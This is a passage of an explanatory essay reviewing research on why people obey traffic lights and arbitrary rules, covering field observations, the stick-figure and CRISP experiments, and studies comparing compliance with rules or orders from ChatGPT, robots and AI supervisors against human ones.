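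Bystanders can be just as effective at getting people to obey a signal. In *Two Cheers for Anarchism* (2012), the political scientist James C. Scott describes a junction outside the railway station in Neubrandenburg, in eastern Germany, where he waited for a late train once a week in the summer of 1990. The land is flat and he could see about a mile of empty road each way, yet fifty or sixty people would stand at the kerb for four or five minutes until the light changed. In about five hours of watching, he saw perhaps two people cross on red, and the others scolded them both times. Scott himself crossed on red only on days when his German had gone well and he felt brave enough to face the glares.

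In an earlier study, Pelé and colleagues similarly found that 67 per cent of French pedestrians and 6.9 per cent of Japanese pedestrians crossed on red when nobody else was near. Both rates were well above those in the 2017 study, where other people were often present, but differences between the two studies' sites may explain part of the gap.

Children have an even stronger effect on whether people obey. Fabbri and Hoeppner, in *Compliance Externalities And The Role Model Effect on Law Abidance*, tested whether people obey partly to set a good example. In 2015 their observers sat near two cycle crossings in Hamburg with a recording sheet hidden inside a book. They counted a cyclist as obeying the light only if the road had been clear of vehicles for at least seven seconds, so that fear of traffic could not explain the wait. Among the 445 cyclists, 67.9 per cent rode through the red when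 no child was nearby, compared with 10.4 per cent when a child was present. Adult bystanders made only a small difference.

Fabbri and Hoeppner found that the violation rate was still only 14.6 per cent when the children present were in pushchairs, bike seats or an adult's arms, which suggests that cyclists were not stopping only because small children run about unpredictably. They then asked 309 people to imagine the junction, and asked those who said they would wait why they would do so. Of six possible motives, only the wish not to set a bad example carried clearly more weight when the scene included children. The question about that motive also mentioned how others would see the respondent, so it mixed two motives, and the researchers did not control when children turned up at the real crossings. Even so, the drop in violations when children were present is very large, and it is hard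 to explain by fines, which were no more likely when a child was there.

Scott had encountered this motive himself when he stepped into an empty road in the Netherlands. His companion, a retired Dutch scholar who was a Maoist and something of a firebrand in university politics, told him to wait because crossing "would be a bad example for the children".

These reasons for obeying a light have little to do with its authority. A cyclist who waits in order to set an example for a child may think the rule pointless at that moment and still want the child to learn it. Street studies cannot easily remove such motives, because somebody is usually watching, so some experimenters have moved the traffic light onto a computer screen.

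### Waiting, traffic and cameras

Studies mostly support the National Safety Council's principle about long waits. Von Stülpnagel and colleagues cite a study in which cyclists were 2.7 times as likely to ride through reds of more than 60 seconds as through shorter ones. *Evaluating the effects of external factors on pedestrian violations at signalized intersections* (Afshari, Ayati and Barakchi, 2021) estimated that in Mashhad, Iran, each additional unit of red time, presumably a second, raised pedestrian violations by 2.2 per cent. *Pedestrian red-light violations and other safety-related behaviours at signalised crosswalks* (2024) found that signal cycle length also affected violations in Accra. Pellecuer and Chusseau found no clear effect of the maximum wait in Montreal, but they compared only ten junctions.

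A Montreal study covered 6,623 pedestrians in July 2018. At signals with a countdown display, 11 per cent crossed on red, compared with 24 per cent at signals without one. People may find it easier to obey a signal when they know how much time they have. However, the city had not assigned the displays at random, and busier or wider junctions may have been more likely to get them.

The strongest pattern in Montreal was that fewer people crossed on red at junctions with more motor traffic, with a correlation of −0.88 across the sites. Pedestrians in Mashhad behaved the same way. Much of what looks like obedience to the light may therefore be caution about traffic. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) describes a trade fair demonstration in which 65 of 208 pedestrian crossings in front of an automated shuttle were on red. Most of these pedestrians were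 testing whether the shuttle would stop, and it did, with delays that sometimes exceeded 40 seconds. Trade fair visitors are more inclined than commuters to test an automated shuttle, but the case suggests that people are less likely to obey a red light once they expect the traffic to yield.

Red-light cameras give drivers a stronger incentive to stop by making a fine much more likely. The economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher studied Houston, where voters ended the camera programme in a referendum. Using twelve years of police accident records, they found that the cameras had changed the mix of collisions, but they found no evidence of fewer accidents or injuries overall. Cameras can make drivers more obedient without making a junction safer, because a driver who fears a fine may brake sharply at a yellow light and be hit by the car behind.

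Not every violation is dangerous. Pelé and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that crossing on red carries eight times the collision risk of crossing on green, but von Stülpnagel and colleagues cite an observational study that recorded 1,124 red-light violations by cyclists and only one conflict with another road user. Both findings can be true, because eight times a very small risk is still small and people choose when to cross. In Accra, more than 98 per cent of pedestrians checked for oncoming traffic before and while crossing.

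### When the lights go out

Scott drew a political lesson from Neubrandenburg. He argued that the traffic light replaced the give-and-take between road users with a traffic engineer's judgment, and that people who wait at an empty junction have suspended their own judgment out of habit or fear. He thought Germans could have used more practice at breaking laws before the day when it mattered, so he recommended "anarchist calisthenics", breaking some trivial and senseless law every day or so to stay in shape.

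Power cuts offer a rough test of what people do when traffic signals stop working. Rolling blackouts in Johannesburg have left junctions dark for hours. Overdevest, who lives in the inner city and crosses its streets on foot, writes that drivers then approach slowly and treat the junction as a four-way stop, and that crossing feels safer than when the lights work because minibus taxis often ignore red lights. Police officers and company-sponsored traffic directors take over some busy junctions at peak hours. At others, people who usually beg at the roadside direct the traffic. Drivers follow their directions even though they hold no official position, and grateful drivers pay them.

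This account fits Scott's view that people can coordinate without a signal, but it comes from one resident and includes no crash figures. It also describes drivers replacing one rule with another they already knew, and people at the busiest places soon wanting someone to direct them again.

Scott's main evidence comes from Drachten, a Dutch town where the traffic engineer Hans Monderman removed the signals from a junction that carried 22,000 cars a day. Monderman believed that drivers take more care when a junction feels dangerous, and that signs and signals take their eyes off the road. By Scott's figures, the junction had 36 crashes in the four years before the change and two in the two years after, a fall from nine a year to one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Do traffic laws cause accidents?* went further, citing the European experience as evidence that removing all signs would make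 roads much safer.

The figures do not support so strong a conclusion, because Monderman replaced the lights with a roundabout, a longer cycle path and a pedestrian area. A roundabout itself regulates drivers by making them slow down and turn, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the signal. Two years at one junction is also a small sample, and if the town chose a junction with an unusually bad record, crashes would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Dutch law helped too, because it presumes that the driver is at fault, rather than the cyclist or pedestrian, when blame is unclear. Portishead, a town in the west of England, came closer to simply removing the signals. It switched them off at a busy junction in 2009 and left them off after queues shortened. One junction has too few crashes for a short trial to measure safety, though it can measure queues.

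Scott's history is weaker than his observation. He says the traffic light was invented in the United States after the First World War, which was decades after the policeman's signal at Westminster. More importantly, the give-and-take he thinks it replaced was not very mutual by then. Norton describes motorists forcing pedestrians off the road with the speed and weight of their cars wherever no policeman stopped them. A red light takes away some of a pedestrian's freedom, but it also gives slow walkers a turn to cross that drivers might not otherwise give them.

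Scott's argument is stronger for the crowd at Neubrandenburg, who waited even though they could see that the road was empty. But the street counts suggest that such crowds are far from universal. Two-thirds of the Hamburg cyclists with no child nearby crossed on red when the road was clear, as did most of the pedestrians who reached a red light in Strasbourg. People in both cities still use practical judgment to decide when to obey the signals.

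## Why do people wait at a red light when waiting only costs them?

More than half of participants wait at the on-screen red light, even though every second of waiting costs them money. The light has no cars, police or neighbours around it and serves no purpose, so they can hardly be waiting because of what the rule achieves.

### Five red lights and a stick figure

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, designed the original task and ran it at Maastricht University. Each participant controlled a stick figure that walked across the screen past five red lights. The figure stopped automatically at each light, which turned green five seconds later, but the participant could press a "Walk" button before then. Participants started with €8 and lost 8 cents a second. Walking used up about €2, so people who never waited kept about €6, and people who waited at every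 light kept €4 at most. The instructions said, "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." If anyone asked what would happen if they crossed on red, the experimenter replied that the instructions contained everything relevant.

Most participants (62.5 per cent) waited for green at all five lights. A purely selfish person would not have waited at any of them. Generosity cannot explain the waiting either, because waiting did not affect anyone else's pay.

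Kimbrough and Vostroknutov explain the waiting with a formula. If a participant gains *x* euros by not waiting, where *x* lies between 0 and 2, their satisfaction is *x* − φ*g*(*x*/2). The function *g* measures how serious the breach is and rises faster and faster as the breach grows, while φ measures how much the participant minds breaking rules. Someone with a φ of zero rushes every light and takes the whole €2, and someone with a very high φ waits at all of them. The time a person spends waiting is therefore a rough measure of φ.

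The formula does not explain why people mind, but it predicts that people who wait at the lights will also follow other norms, if φ belongs to the person and not to the task. To test this, the experimenters had participants play a game in groups of four, in which each player could keep tokens or put them into a common pot that benefited everyone. Without telling the players, they put the longest waiters together and the shortest waiters together. By the tenth round, groups of long waiters were contributing 64 per cent of their tokens and groups of short waiters 29 per cent. In randomly mixed groups, waiting time did not predict how much a person gave, so long waiters are not simply more generous. They seem to cooperate as long as the others in their group do. There were only nine groups of each kind, but the result suggests that the screen task measures something that also affects behaviour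 in other settings.

### One red light and 14,034 people

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, simplified the task and gave it, or questions about it, to 14,034 people. They recruited most of the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. A circle replaced the stick figure, and there was only one light, which turned green after 12 seconds. Participants started with 20 units, worth a dollar in total, and lost one unit a second. According to the paper's supplementary information, people who jumped the light typically earned 85 cents and people who waited earned 35 cents, on top of a flat fee of 50 cents. Waiting cost people more than half of what they could have earned in the task.

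The researchers organised their experiments with a framework called CRISP, in which conformity (C) depends on four things:

- respect for rules (R)
- extrinsic incentives (I), such as pay and penalties
- social expectations (S)
- social preferences (P), meaning concern for what happens to other people

Social expectations can be descriptive (beliefs about what other people do) or normative (beliefs about what other people approve of). CRISP is more of a checklist than a theory, because it lists four motives without a rule for combining them. It also classes any compliance that incentives, expectations and effects on others do not explain as respect for rules. A motive missing from the list, such as habit or politeness towards the researchers, would therefore count as respect.

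In the first experiment, participants acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule hurt nobody. Of the 4,970 people who went straight from the instructions to the task, 70.0 per cent waited. Another 2,762 people first had to answer two questions about how much they would earn by waiting and by jumping the light, and 57.8 per cent of them waited.

The difference of 12 points suggests that some people in the larger group waited because they had not understood what it would cost. But the questions may also have encouraged some people to break the rule. The researchers acknowledge in the published peer review file for *Why people follow rules* that asking what people would earn by breaking the rule also hints that breaking it is allowed. Whichever explanation is right, 57.8 per cent is the better estimate of how many people knowingly pay to follow a pointless rule.

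Participants did not know how long the light would stay red, and one reviewer suggested that they might have expected a shorter wait. The researchers answered that people could stop waiting at any second. Their repeated trials are better evidence against the reviewer's explanation. Among participants who did the task alone three times and had answered the questions, 50 per cent waited the first time, 63 per cent the second and 59 per cent the third. If people had waited only because they expected the light to change sooner, compliance should have fallen once they had sat through the 12 seconds.

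### What other people do and think

The second experiment measured social expectations. Gächter and colleagues asked 99 people who had never done the task to rate how socially appropriate most people would find each choice, and gave them a bonus if their rating matched another rater's. Nearly 80 per cent rated waiting very appropriate, and about 90 per cent rated jumping the light somewhat or very inappropriate. A separate group of 95 guessed what percentage of people would wait, and their median guess was 60 per cent, which was about right.

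These ratings are surprising because the rule protects nobody. On Hart's account, obligations come from rules that people think are important, but here one sentence in the instructions was enough to make people expect criticism for breaking the rule.

To test whether such expectations change behaviour, the researchers asked other participants to choose between waiting and jumping the light in five scenarios, knowing what each choice would pay. In the scenario where at most a fifth of other people waited, 28.5 per cent of participants chose to wait, compared with 56 per cent in the scenario where more than four-fifths waited. A different group saw scenarios about how many people disapproved of jumping the light, and the share who chose to wait rose from 35 to 56 per cent as disapproval became more common.

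About 30 per cent of participants switched from jumping the light to waiting once enough other people waited or disapproved, and roughly another third jumped it in every scenario. When the researchers added answers from a later repeat, 22 to 23 per cent of people waited in all five scenarios. Gächter and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound on the share of people who respect rules for their own sake, but that is not quite right. Each participant saw only one set of scenarios, so someone who waits whatever others do may still care what others think.

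The third experiment showed participants other people's behaviour instead of asking them to imagine it, which one reviewer considered a rather cold exercise. Participants did the task once alone and then again, either alone or beside one to six other circles that replayed the movements of earlier participants. On the second attempt, 77 per cent of people who saw no other circles waited, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw six circles all jump the light. A single rule-breaker in a larger group lowered compliance by about 8 percentage points. When all the circles waited, compliance rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance. People probably already expected most others to wait, so they learned little from watching them wait.

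Seeing others break the rule also affected people once they were alone again. On a third attempt, those who had seen more rule-breakers were somewhat more likely to break it themselves. Yet even after seeing six people out of six ignore the rule, more than half of participants still paid to follow it. A reviewer warned against reading too much into this result, because participants saw their peers only once. Someone who moves to a city full of jaywalkers might wait at red lights at first but stop waiting after a month.

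People also follow bad examples when no traffic light or waiting is involved. In *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation*, Engel (2021) offered 178 participants money for each of 48 on-screen sliders they moved, but told them not to move more than a certain number. The limits were plainly arbitrary and nobody enforced them. The more people in a group of six broke the rule, the more likely the others were to break it, and the further they went beyond the limit. Engel also asked participants what they would do in everyday situations. Other people's violations had the most influence on speeding, less on tax evasion and none on littering, so the strength of the effect evidently depends on the rule.

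### Adding a victim and a penalty

Real rules usually protect somebody, and people who break them are often punished. In their fourth experiment, Gächter and colleagues added these features one at a time, with about 500 people in each version. Every participant answered the questions about earnings first.

The baseline repeated the original task, and 55 per cent of participants waited. In the next version the researchers set aside a dollar for the Red Cross and cancelled the donation if the participant jumped the light. Compliance rose to 61 per cent, a small increase given that jumping the light gained participants about 50 cents and cost the charity a dollar. The researchers then left the donation rule in place and added random checks. If the computer checked a participant who had jumped the light, it took all their earnings from the task.

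People who care only about money should wait if a penalty of this kind is likely enough to make rushing pay less on average. Suppose that rushing leaves a participant with 16 units and waiting leaves 8. If rushing carries a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, it pays 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 units on average. That is still far more than 8, so the penalty should change nothing. At a 90 per cent chance, rushing pays 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 units on average, so everyone should wait. The two choices pay the same on average when the chance is 50 per cent. With the actual payoffs of about 17 and 7 units, the break-even chance is 59 per cent, and the conclusions about the 10 and 90 per cent risks are the same.

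| Version | Average payoff from rushing (illustrative) | Payoff from waiting (illustrative) | People who actually waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 8 | 55% |
| Breaking the rule cancels a $1 donation | 16 | 8 | 61% |
| Donation and a 10% risk of losing everything | 14.4 | 8 | 62% |
| Donation and a 90% risk of losing everything | 1.6 | 8 | 78% |

The payoffs predict the changes in compliance fairly well. The weak penalty left rushing more profitable than waiting and had almost no effect, while the strong penalty made waiting more profitable and raised compliance by 16 points. With samples of this size, the experiment could have missed an effect of five or six points from the weak penalty, but it is unlikely to have missed a large one. On the legal account of obligation, even a penalty too small to deter anyone should have some effect. The experiment found no sign of this, perhaps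 because the instructions had already told people the rule.

The arithmetic is much worse at predicting how many people comply in each version. If participants cared only about money, none would wait in the first three versions, but more than half did. Everyone would wait in the last version, but 22 per cent did not. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some of these people gambled on escaping the check, that others expected widespread disobedience and went along with it, and that about 6 per cent would break the rule in any circumstances, possibly out of defiance. Some may also have been confused, though the researchers told a reviewer that they did not know how many. If so, confusion probably also led some people to wait in the first three versions, where waiting cost them money.

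The same reviewer asked which of the four motives is the most powerful. The researchers replied in the review file that they could not tell from their design, because each person took part in only one version and the motives were added cumulatively. They added a table comparing the size of each effect, but the comparison depends on the order in which they introduced the motives. The strong penalty came last, when 62 per cent of people were already complying, so it could have added at most 38 points and might have looked more powerful if it had come first. The results do support the narrower claim that most of the compliance was present before the researchers added any victim or penalty.

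In all these versions, following the rule was either harmless or good for a charity. Another reviewer proposed a harder test of obedience, in which following the rule would hurt someone. The researchers acknowledged that real rules can require people to do terrible things, but they did not run that test.

### Were participants just pleasing the researchers?

The most obvious objection is that participants waited because researchers had told them to. Psychologists and economists call this an experimenter demand effect and usually try to eliminate it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov argue that it is useful here, because people would not care what an experimenter wants unless they cared about norms. Gächter and colleagues similarly say that every rule makes a demand, so people's response to that demand is what they set out to study.

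This is a good answer to the objection that the waiting is not real obedience, but it also narrows the conclusion. If people waited to oblige a researcher, the experiments measure deference to researchers, and people may defer less to a landlord or a parking authority.

A reviewer wondered whether participants might also have waited because they feared a bad rating for breaking the rule, since people on Mechanical Turk need good approval ratings to get further work. The researchers pointed to a repeat of the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham, where 60.2 per cent of 103 students waited even though they had no ratings to protect. Fear of a bad rating is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the laboratory staff knew who the students were, which could have given the students a different reason to behave well. Neither setting removes both pressures, although it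 would be a coincidence if two different pressures produced nearly the same result.

Patience may also explain why people wait, because waiting takes self-control whether or not there is a rule, and people who described themselves as patient were more likely to wait. But compliance is about as high in a task that involves no waiting. In a later experiment by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, participants put balls into a blue or a yellow bucket. The rule was to use the blue bucket, although the yellow one paid more. Across 1,138 people in five countries, the average compliance rate was 56 per cent.

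In other repeats of the traffic-light task, or of a version without the light, compliance was 58 per cent among 363 Americans, 55 per cent among 192 Swedes and 53 per cent among 10- to 20-year-olds in Berlin. But when the researchers ran the task again on Mechanical Turk in 2021, only 25 per cent of 381 people complied. The supplementary information attributes this to bad data. About 60 per cent of the participants had internet addresses that suggested they were hiding their location, and 40 per cent said they had done a similar task before. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because only 32 per cent of the people who said they were new to the task complied. When the researchers also excluded the suspicious addresses, only 40 newcomers who had done the traffic-light version remained, too few to settle the matter.

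The other results are consistent enough that the failed run was probably due more to the website in 2021 than to how obedient people are. It may also be weak evidence that people who do many such tasks for a living learn to ignore rules that nobody enforces, since compliance was 15 per cent among participants who had done something similar before.

### The light, the sentence and the people who wrote it

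A participant who waits could be obeying the light, the written rule, or the researchers who wrote it. Two variations on the task help separate the effect of the light from that of the rule.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also gave 48 participants the same five lights at the same cost without telling them to wait. The instructions stated only that each light would turn green five seconds after the figure reached it. Just 12.5 per cent, or about six people, waited at every light, and the average waiting time fell from 22.5 seconds to 10.4.

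Gächter and colleagues replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, and told 1,251 people: "The rule is to wait in the grey area until the cross disappears." Of these, 59.7 per cent waited, about the same share as with a traffic light.

Removing the light therefore made almost no difference, while removing the sentence stating the rule eliminated most of the compliance. The comparison crosses two studies, and the group that saw no rule was small, but the difference is too large to be chance. A red light on a screen seems to have little authority until people are told there is a rule. Real drivers don't need to be told because they learned the traffic code long ago. This fits Himma's view that drivers obey the rule's authors, not the light. Having read the rule moments earlier may also help explain why most people waited on screen, when two-thirds of the Hamburg cyclists with no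 child nearby rode through on a clear road.

It is harder to tell whether participants followed the rule because they respected rules in general or because they deferred to the people who stated it. In both studies, those people were researchers who had designed the task and were paying for it. Kimbrough, who was one of the four reviewers and signed his report, noted in the review file that people who followed the rule in his own studies did not score higher on a questionnaire about respect for authority. This is some evidence against simple deference, but people can go along with a researcher's instruction without thinking of authority as one of their moral values.

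A better test would keep the rule the same and change who sets it. One reviewer suggested comparing rules from friends and enemies, or from relatives and strangers. Gächter and colleagues left this question to future research, and another experiment addresses it by having ChatGPT set the rule.

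## Do people obey a machine as readily as a person?

When a rule is arbitrary and harms nobody, Americans follow it about as often when told that ChatGPT chose it as when told that a person did. In most studies where the work was dull or the instruction concerned right and wrong, people followed a human more than a machine. The most dramatic of these studies, in which a robot ordered people to give electric shocks, did not find this difference.

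### The coins task

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) replaced the traffic light with a row of coins. Each participant started with 20 coins, worth 10 cents each, and lost one every second until they pressed a "Stop" button. The screen also showed a minus sign, which turned into a plus sign after 12 seconds. The rule was to press the button only after the sign had changed. Pressing it at once earned $2, while following the rule earned at most 80 cents. Before starting, participants had to calculate what they would earn by pressing at two different times, so they could see that waiting cost money.

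The experiment ran online in December 2025 with 977 US adults. Of these, 487 read in the instructions that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other 490 read that a fellow user of Prolific, the recruitment website, had. Participants had to correctly answer a question about who chose the rule before they could begin. ChatGPT's rule was followed by 64.3 per cent of participants and the person's by 63.9 per cent.

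The researchers had predicted that people would follow the human's rule more often. Participants did feel closer to other Prolific users than to ChatGPT. They slid two circles together to show closeness on a scale from 1 to 11, and averaged 5.7 for Prolific users and 3.9 for ChatGPT. Those in the ChatGPT group knew that a machine had chosen the rule and tended to disagree that it felt as if it came from a real person, but they still mostly followed it by waiting.

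A study with too few participants can miss a real difference, so Suri and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 6.7 percentage points, a related study's upper estimate of how far the wish to please an experimenter shifts compliance. The plausible range for the difference runs from about five points lower for ChatGPT to about five points higher. This rules out a gap as large as the threshold, but compliance with ChatGPT's rule could still be three or four points lower. In the related study, 55 per cent of people followed a rule from a Prolific user, nine points fewer than in this one, so compliance evidently varies more between studies than it did between ChatGPT and a person within this study.

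People who felt closer to the rule's source were not reliably more likely to follow the rule in the task itself. The researchers also used a method from work on the CRISP framework, asking participants what they would do if various shares of other people followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. In these hypothetical cases, though, each extra point of felt closeness was associated with about two percentage points more compliance, whether the source was ChatGPT or a person. For example, if hardly anyone disapproved, 51 per cent of those who felt closer to ChatGPT said they would follow its rule, compared with 37 per cent of those who felt more distant.

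Nobody varied closeness experimentally, and participants reported it only after the task, so it may not have caused them to comply. If it did, compliance with ChatGPT should be three or four points lower, because participants rated it nearly two points lower on the closeness scale. This experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size.

### Whose rule was it?

It is not clear that anyone in this experiment was obeying ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the rule themselves. They described the task to ChatGPT in 100 separate chats, using the GPT-5 mini model, and asked for a yes or no on whether to introduce the rule. It said yes 45 times. (In an earlier pilot, 28 per cent of 291 Prolific users said they would introduce it.) So ChatGPT "chose" the rule only in a weak sense. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the models in ChatGPT in January 2026, consistently said no to the same question.

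Participants also never interacted with ChatGPT. They read the rule in the researchers' instructions, which said it was the same for everyone in the study, and the researchers repeated the rule just before the coins appeared. Participants who waited may have done so only because they thought the researchers wanted them to, whoever had suggested the rule. If so, Himma would probably call the researchers the authority and ChatGPT at most their consultant.

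The related study is consistent with this reading. Compliance stayed about the same whether the rule came from the experimenters, an anonymous stranger, a supporter of the participant's own political party or a supporter of the other one. People may not care who makes a harmless rule, or the participants may have thought the experimenters were the real source every time.

Machines outside the laboratory usually have human backing too. An employer backs the software that assigns shifts, and a council backs a traffic light. The experiment is relevant to these cases because it suggests that people do not take a rule less seriously when they learn that a machine picked it, as long as humans endorse it. To find out whether ChatGPT has any authority of its own, researchers would have to let it give people the rule directly and make clear that no human cared whether they followed it.

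### A robot in Milgram's experiment

The coins rule cost participants money but hurt nobody else. In the best-known experiments on harmful orders, run in the early 1960s, the American psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited people for what he said was a study of learning. Each participant had to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The learner was an actor and felt nothing. When participants hesitated, a scientist told them to continue. In one version, according to The Psychologist, 26 out of 40 went on to the highest level, two steps past a button labelled "Danger: severe shock".

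Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, repeated a shortened version of Milgram's experiment in Poland. A professor gave orders to 20 people and a robot to another 20. Researchers may now use this procedure only if the supposed shocks stop at 150 volts, so there were ten buttons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 90 per cent of each group pressed all ten. Two people refused the professor, at buttons seven and nine, and two refused the robot, both at button eight.

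This shows that some people will apparently hurt a stranger on a robot's orders, but it does not show that a robot has as much authority as a professor. The 90 per cent who obeyed were 18 of only 20 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 70 and 97 per cent. The obedience rate for the robot could be 20 points lower than for the professor, or it could be higher, and the experiment was too small to detect the difference.

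The study also has a ceiling effect because almost everyone obeyed, leaving little room for a difference to appear. The researchers could have expected this, since an earlier Polish replication with a human in charge, reported in The Psychologist, had also found 90 per cent obedience. A fairer comparison would need orders that many people refuse when a professor gives them. Milgram's original machine had 30 switches, which gave participants far more chances to stop, but nobody could ethically run that version now.

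As in the coins task, humans were responsible for the machine. The robot followed a script that the psychologists had written for a university study. Participants may have assumed that the university would not let a robot injure anyone, just as Milgram's participants may have trusted the scientist.

### Dull work under a robot

Boring tasks avoid a ceiling effect, where nearly everyone obeys, because many people want to stop. Researchers at the University of Manitoba had volunteers rename computer files by hand and urged them to keep going for up to 80 minutes. The volunteers took orders from either an experimenter in a lab coat or a Nao, a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice, which the researchers introduced as having advanced artificial intelligence. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by one of the researchers, reports that 86 per cent obeyed the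 human to the end and 46 per cent obeyed the robot.

The researchers had expected people to ignore the robot, but many argued with it, proposed compromises and tried to reason with it, and then often carried on. In a fuller report, *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, the Manitoba group concluded that about half of participants would continue under a robot even after saying they wanted to stop. The group found no effect of the robot's physical form.

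Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, ran a similar test in Poland with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Participants changed the extensions of computer files. The robot or a human experimenter urged them on if, for example, they paused for more than ten seconds. This time 63 per cent obeyed the robot and 75 per cent obeyed the human.

The 12-point gap is much narrower than the one in Manitoba, but a difference that small is hard to measure. A study needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and few laboratory studies with robots have close to that many. Both studies provide stronger evidence that a large share of people will do tedious work because a robot tells them to.

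SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that participants renamed an average of 355 files under the human and 224 under the robot, and took an average of 23 seconds per file under the human and 82 under the robot. These figures do not fit together well, since people who took more than three times as long per file should have finished far fewer than 224. A few very slow participants probably pushed up the average time under the robot. Still, both averages suggest that people worked less under the robot. Counting only who stayed to the end would miss people who stay but stop trying.

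Science in Poland describes 2016 research on evacuating a building during a fire, and says that most people decided to follow a robot even when it chose a dark room with no visible exit. People in a smoky building want to get out and may think that the robot knows the way, so they are relying on it for information. This is closer to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, than to obeying an order one would rather refuse, such as an order to rename files. The experiment had no human guide for comparison.

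### Unethical instructions and moral advice

Studies of imaginary or simulated workplaces have found a clearer preference for human authority. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Whenever the experiments compared the two kinds of supervisor, participants were less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI than from a human. This held in the fourth experiment, which attached real incentives to people's choices, so the result does not only reflect what people imagine they would do. Participants' age and general tendency to comply without dissent affected the size of the difference.

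In *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people resist a machine even when it encourages them to do good, so when people disobey a machine that tells them to do wrong, conscience may not be the reason. Their six experiments had 1,642 participants in China, including those in pilot studies, and asked them to imagine being employees. In the first experiment, participants said how many of the year's 832 weekend hours they would give to environmental volunteering. They then read an email from "Manager Wang" or "Algorithm CSD300" recommending 416 hours, and could revise their answer.

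The researchers measured compliance as the share of the distance that people moved towards the advice:

(final choice − first choice) ÷ (recommendation − first choice)

The score is 0 if someone ignores the advice and 1 if they follow it exactly. Someone who first offers 100 hours, is advised to give 416, and then offers 258 scores 0.5, because they have moved 158 of the 316 hours between their first offer and the advice. The average was 0.67 for the human manager and 0.34 for the algorithm. That difference was only just statistically significant, and was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for age, gender and knowledge of AI. But similar gaps appeared when the supervisor recommended walking for charity (0.64 against 0.45) or donating part of a bonus to a colleague in trouble (1.02 against 0.67).

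These were recommendations, not orders. One email reminded employees that they were free to choose, and a pilot study confirmed that people did not find such requests coercive. The donations were also imaginary. A real employee who has to give up half of a 10,000-yuan bonus might ignore both supervisors equally.

### Perceived mind and the fear of being judged

Lanz and colleagues explain their result by perceived mind, the degree to which people believe that something can think and feel. An employee may assume that a human manager has understood the situation and has a reason for an odd instruction, but doubt that an algorithm has understood anything. In the first experiment, perceived mind helped to account for the gap. The researchers then varied perceived mind directly, comparing two AI supervisors in one experiment and two human supervisors in another.

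Xu and colleagues tested this idea for moral advice and got mixed results. Psychologists divide perceived mind into agency, such as thinking, planning and communicating, and experience, such as feeling pain or pleasure. Participants rated the human far above the algorithm on experience but only somewhat above it on agency. Perceived agency, specifically the ability to communicate, statistically accounted for part of the gap in compliance, while perceived experience did not seem to matter.

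Xu and colleagues' preferred explanation is evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged. People want their boss to think well of them, but most don't crave approval from an algorithm. Participants agreed somewhat more with statements such as "If I perform poorly, Manager Liu will look down on me" when the supervisor was human. This fear accounted for only a little over a tenth of the difference in compliance in the experiment on the colleague in trouble, and about two-fifths in a later experiment.

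The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment that varied participants' fear of being evaluated. Some participants read that their supervisor, either a human or an algorithm, would evaluate everything they did, including their donation to an earthquake appeal. Others read that the supervisor would evaluate only their job performance. When the donation counted, compliance averaged 0.72 for the human and 0.50 for the algorithm. When it did not count, compliance fell to 0.26 overall, and there was no longer a reliable difference between the two supervisors.

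This manipulation changed more than the risk of embarrassment, because a bad evaluation could presumably also harm an employee's career. An algorithm's report could do as much harm as a manager's, yet people complied less with the algorithm. Unless they doubted that anyone would read its report, they probably complied more with the human partly because they didn't want to look mean in front of another person.

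Making the algorithm seem more human also raised its score. In the last experiment, a human supervisor scored 0.72 and an AI supervisor described in the third person as "Algorithm CyBer" scored 0.42. An AI supervisor that gave a friendly greeting and introduced itself in the first person as "Archie" scored 0.62, closing about two-thirds of the gap. This result fits both explanations, since Archie may have seemed more thoughtful, more likely to judge people, or both.

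### An AI that gives its reasons

Giving reasons may also make a machine more influential. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. In a second group, each participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers, and the participant answered only after hearing most of them. The remaining participants heard answers from what they believed was an AI system but was actually a hidden operator playing recordings in a synthetic voice. For some of these participants, the voice added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. On most dilemmas, the actors' and the voice's answers contradicted common moral opinion.

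On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, participants averaged 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The AI without reasons was clearly less influential than the human group. The AI with reasons did not differ significantly from the human group, but with about 40 people in each condition, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

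Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. Their spoken answers differed from the written ones 56 per cent of the time on the call with the actors, compared with 2.6 per cent for the AI with reasons and 0.8 per cent for the bare AI. Many people evidently went along with the group aloud while privately disagreeing, but felt no need to pretend in front of a machine. One participant who heard the bare AI said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

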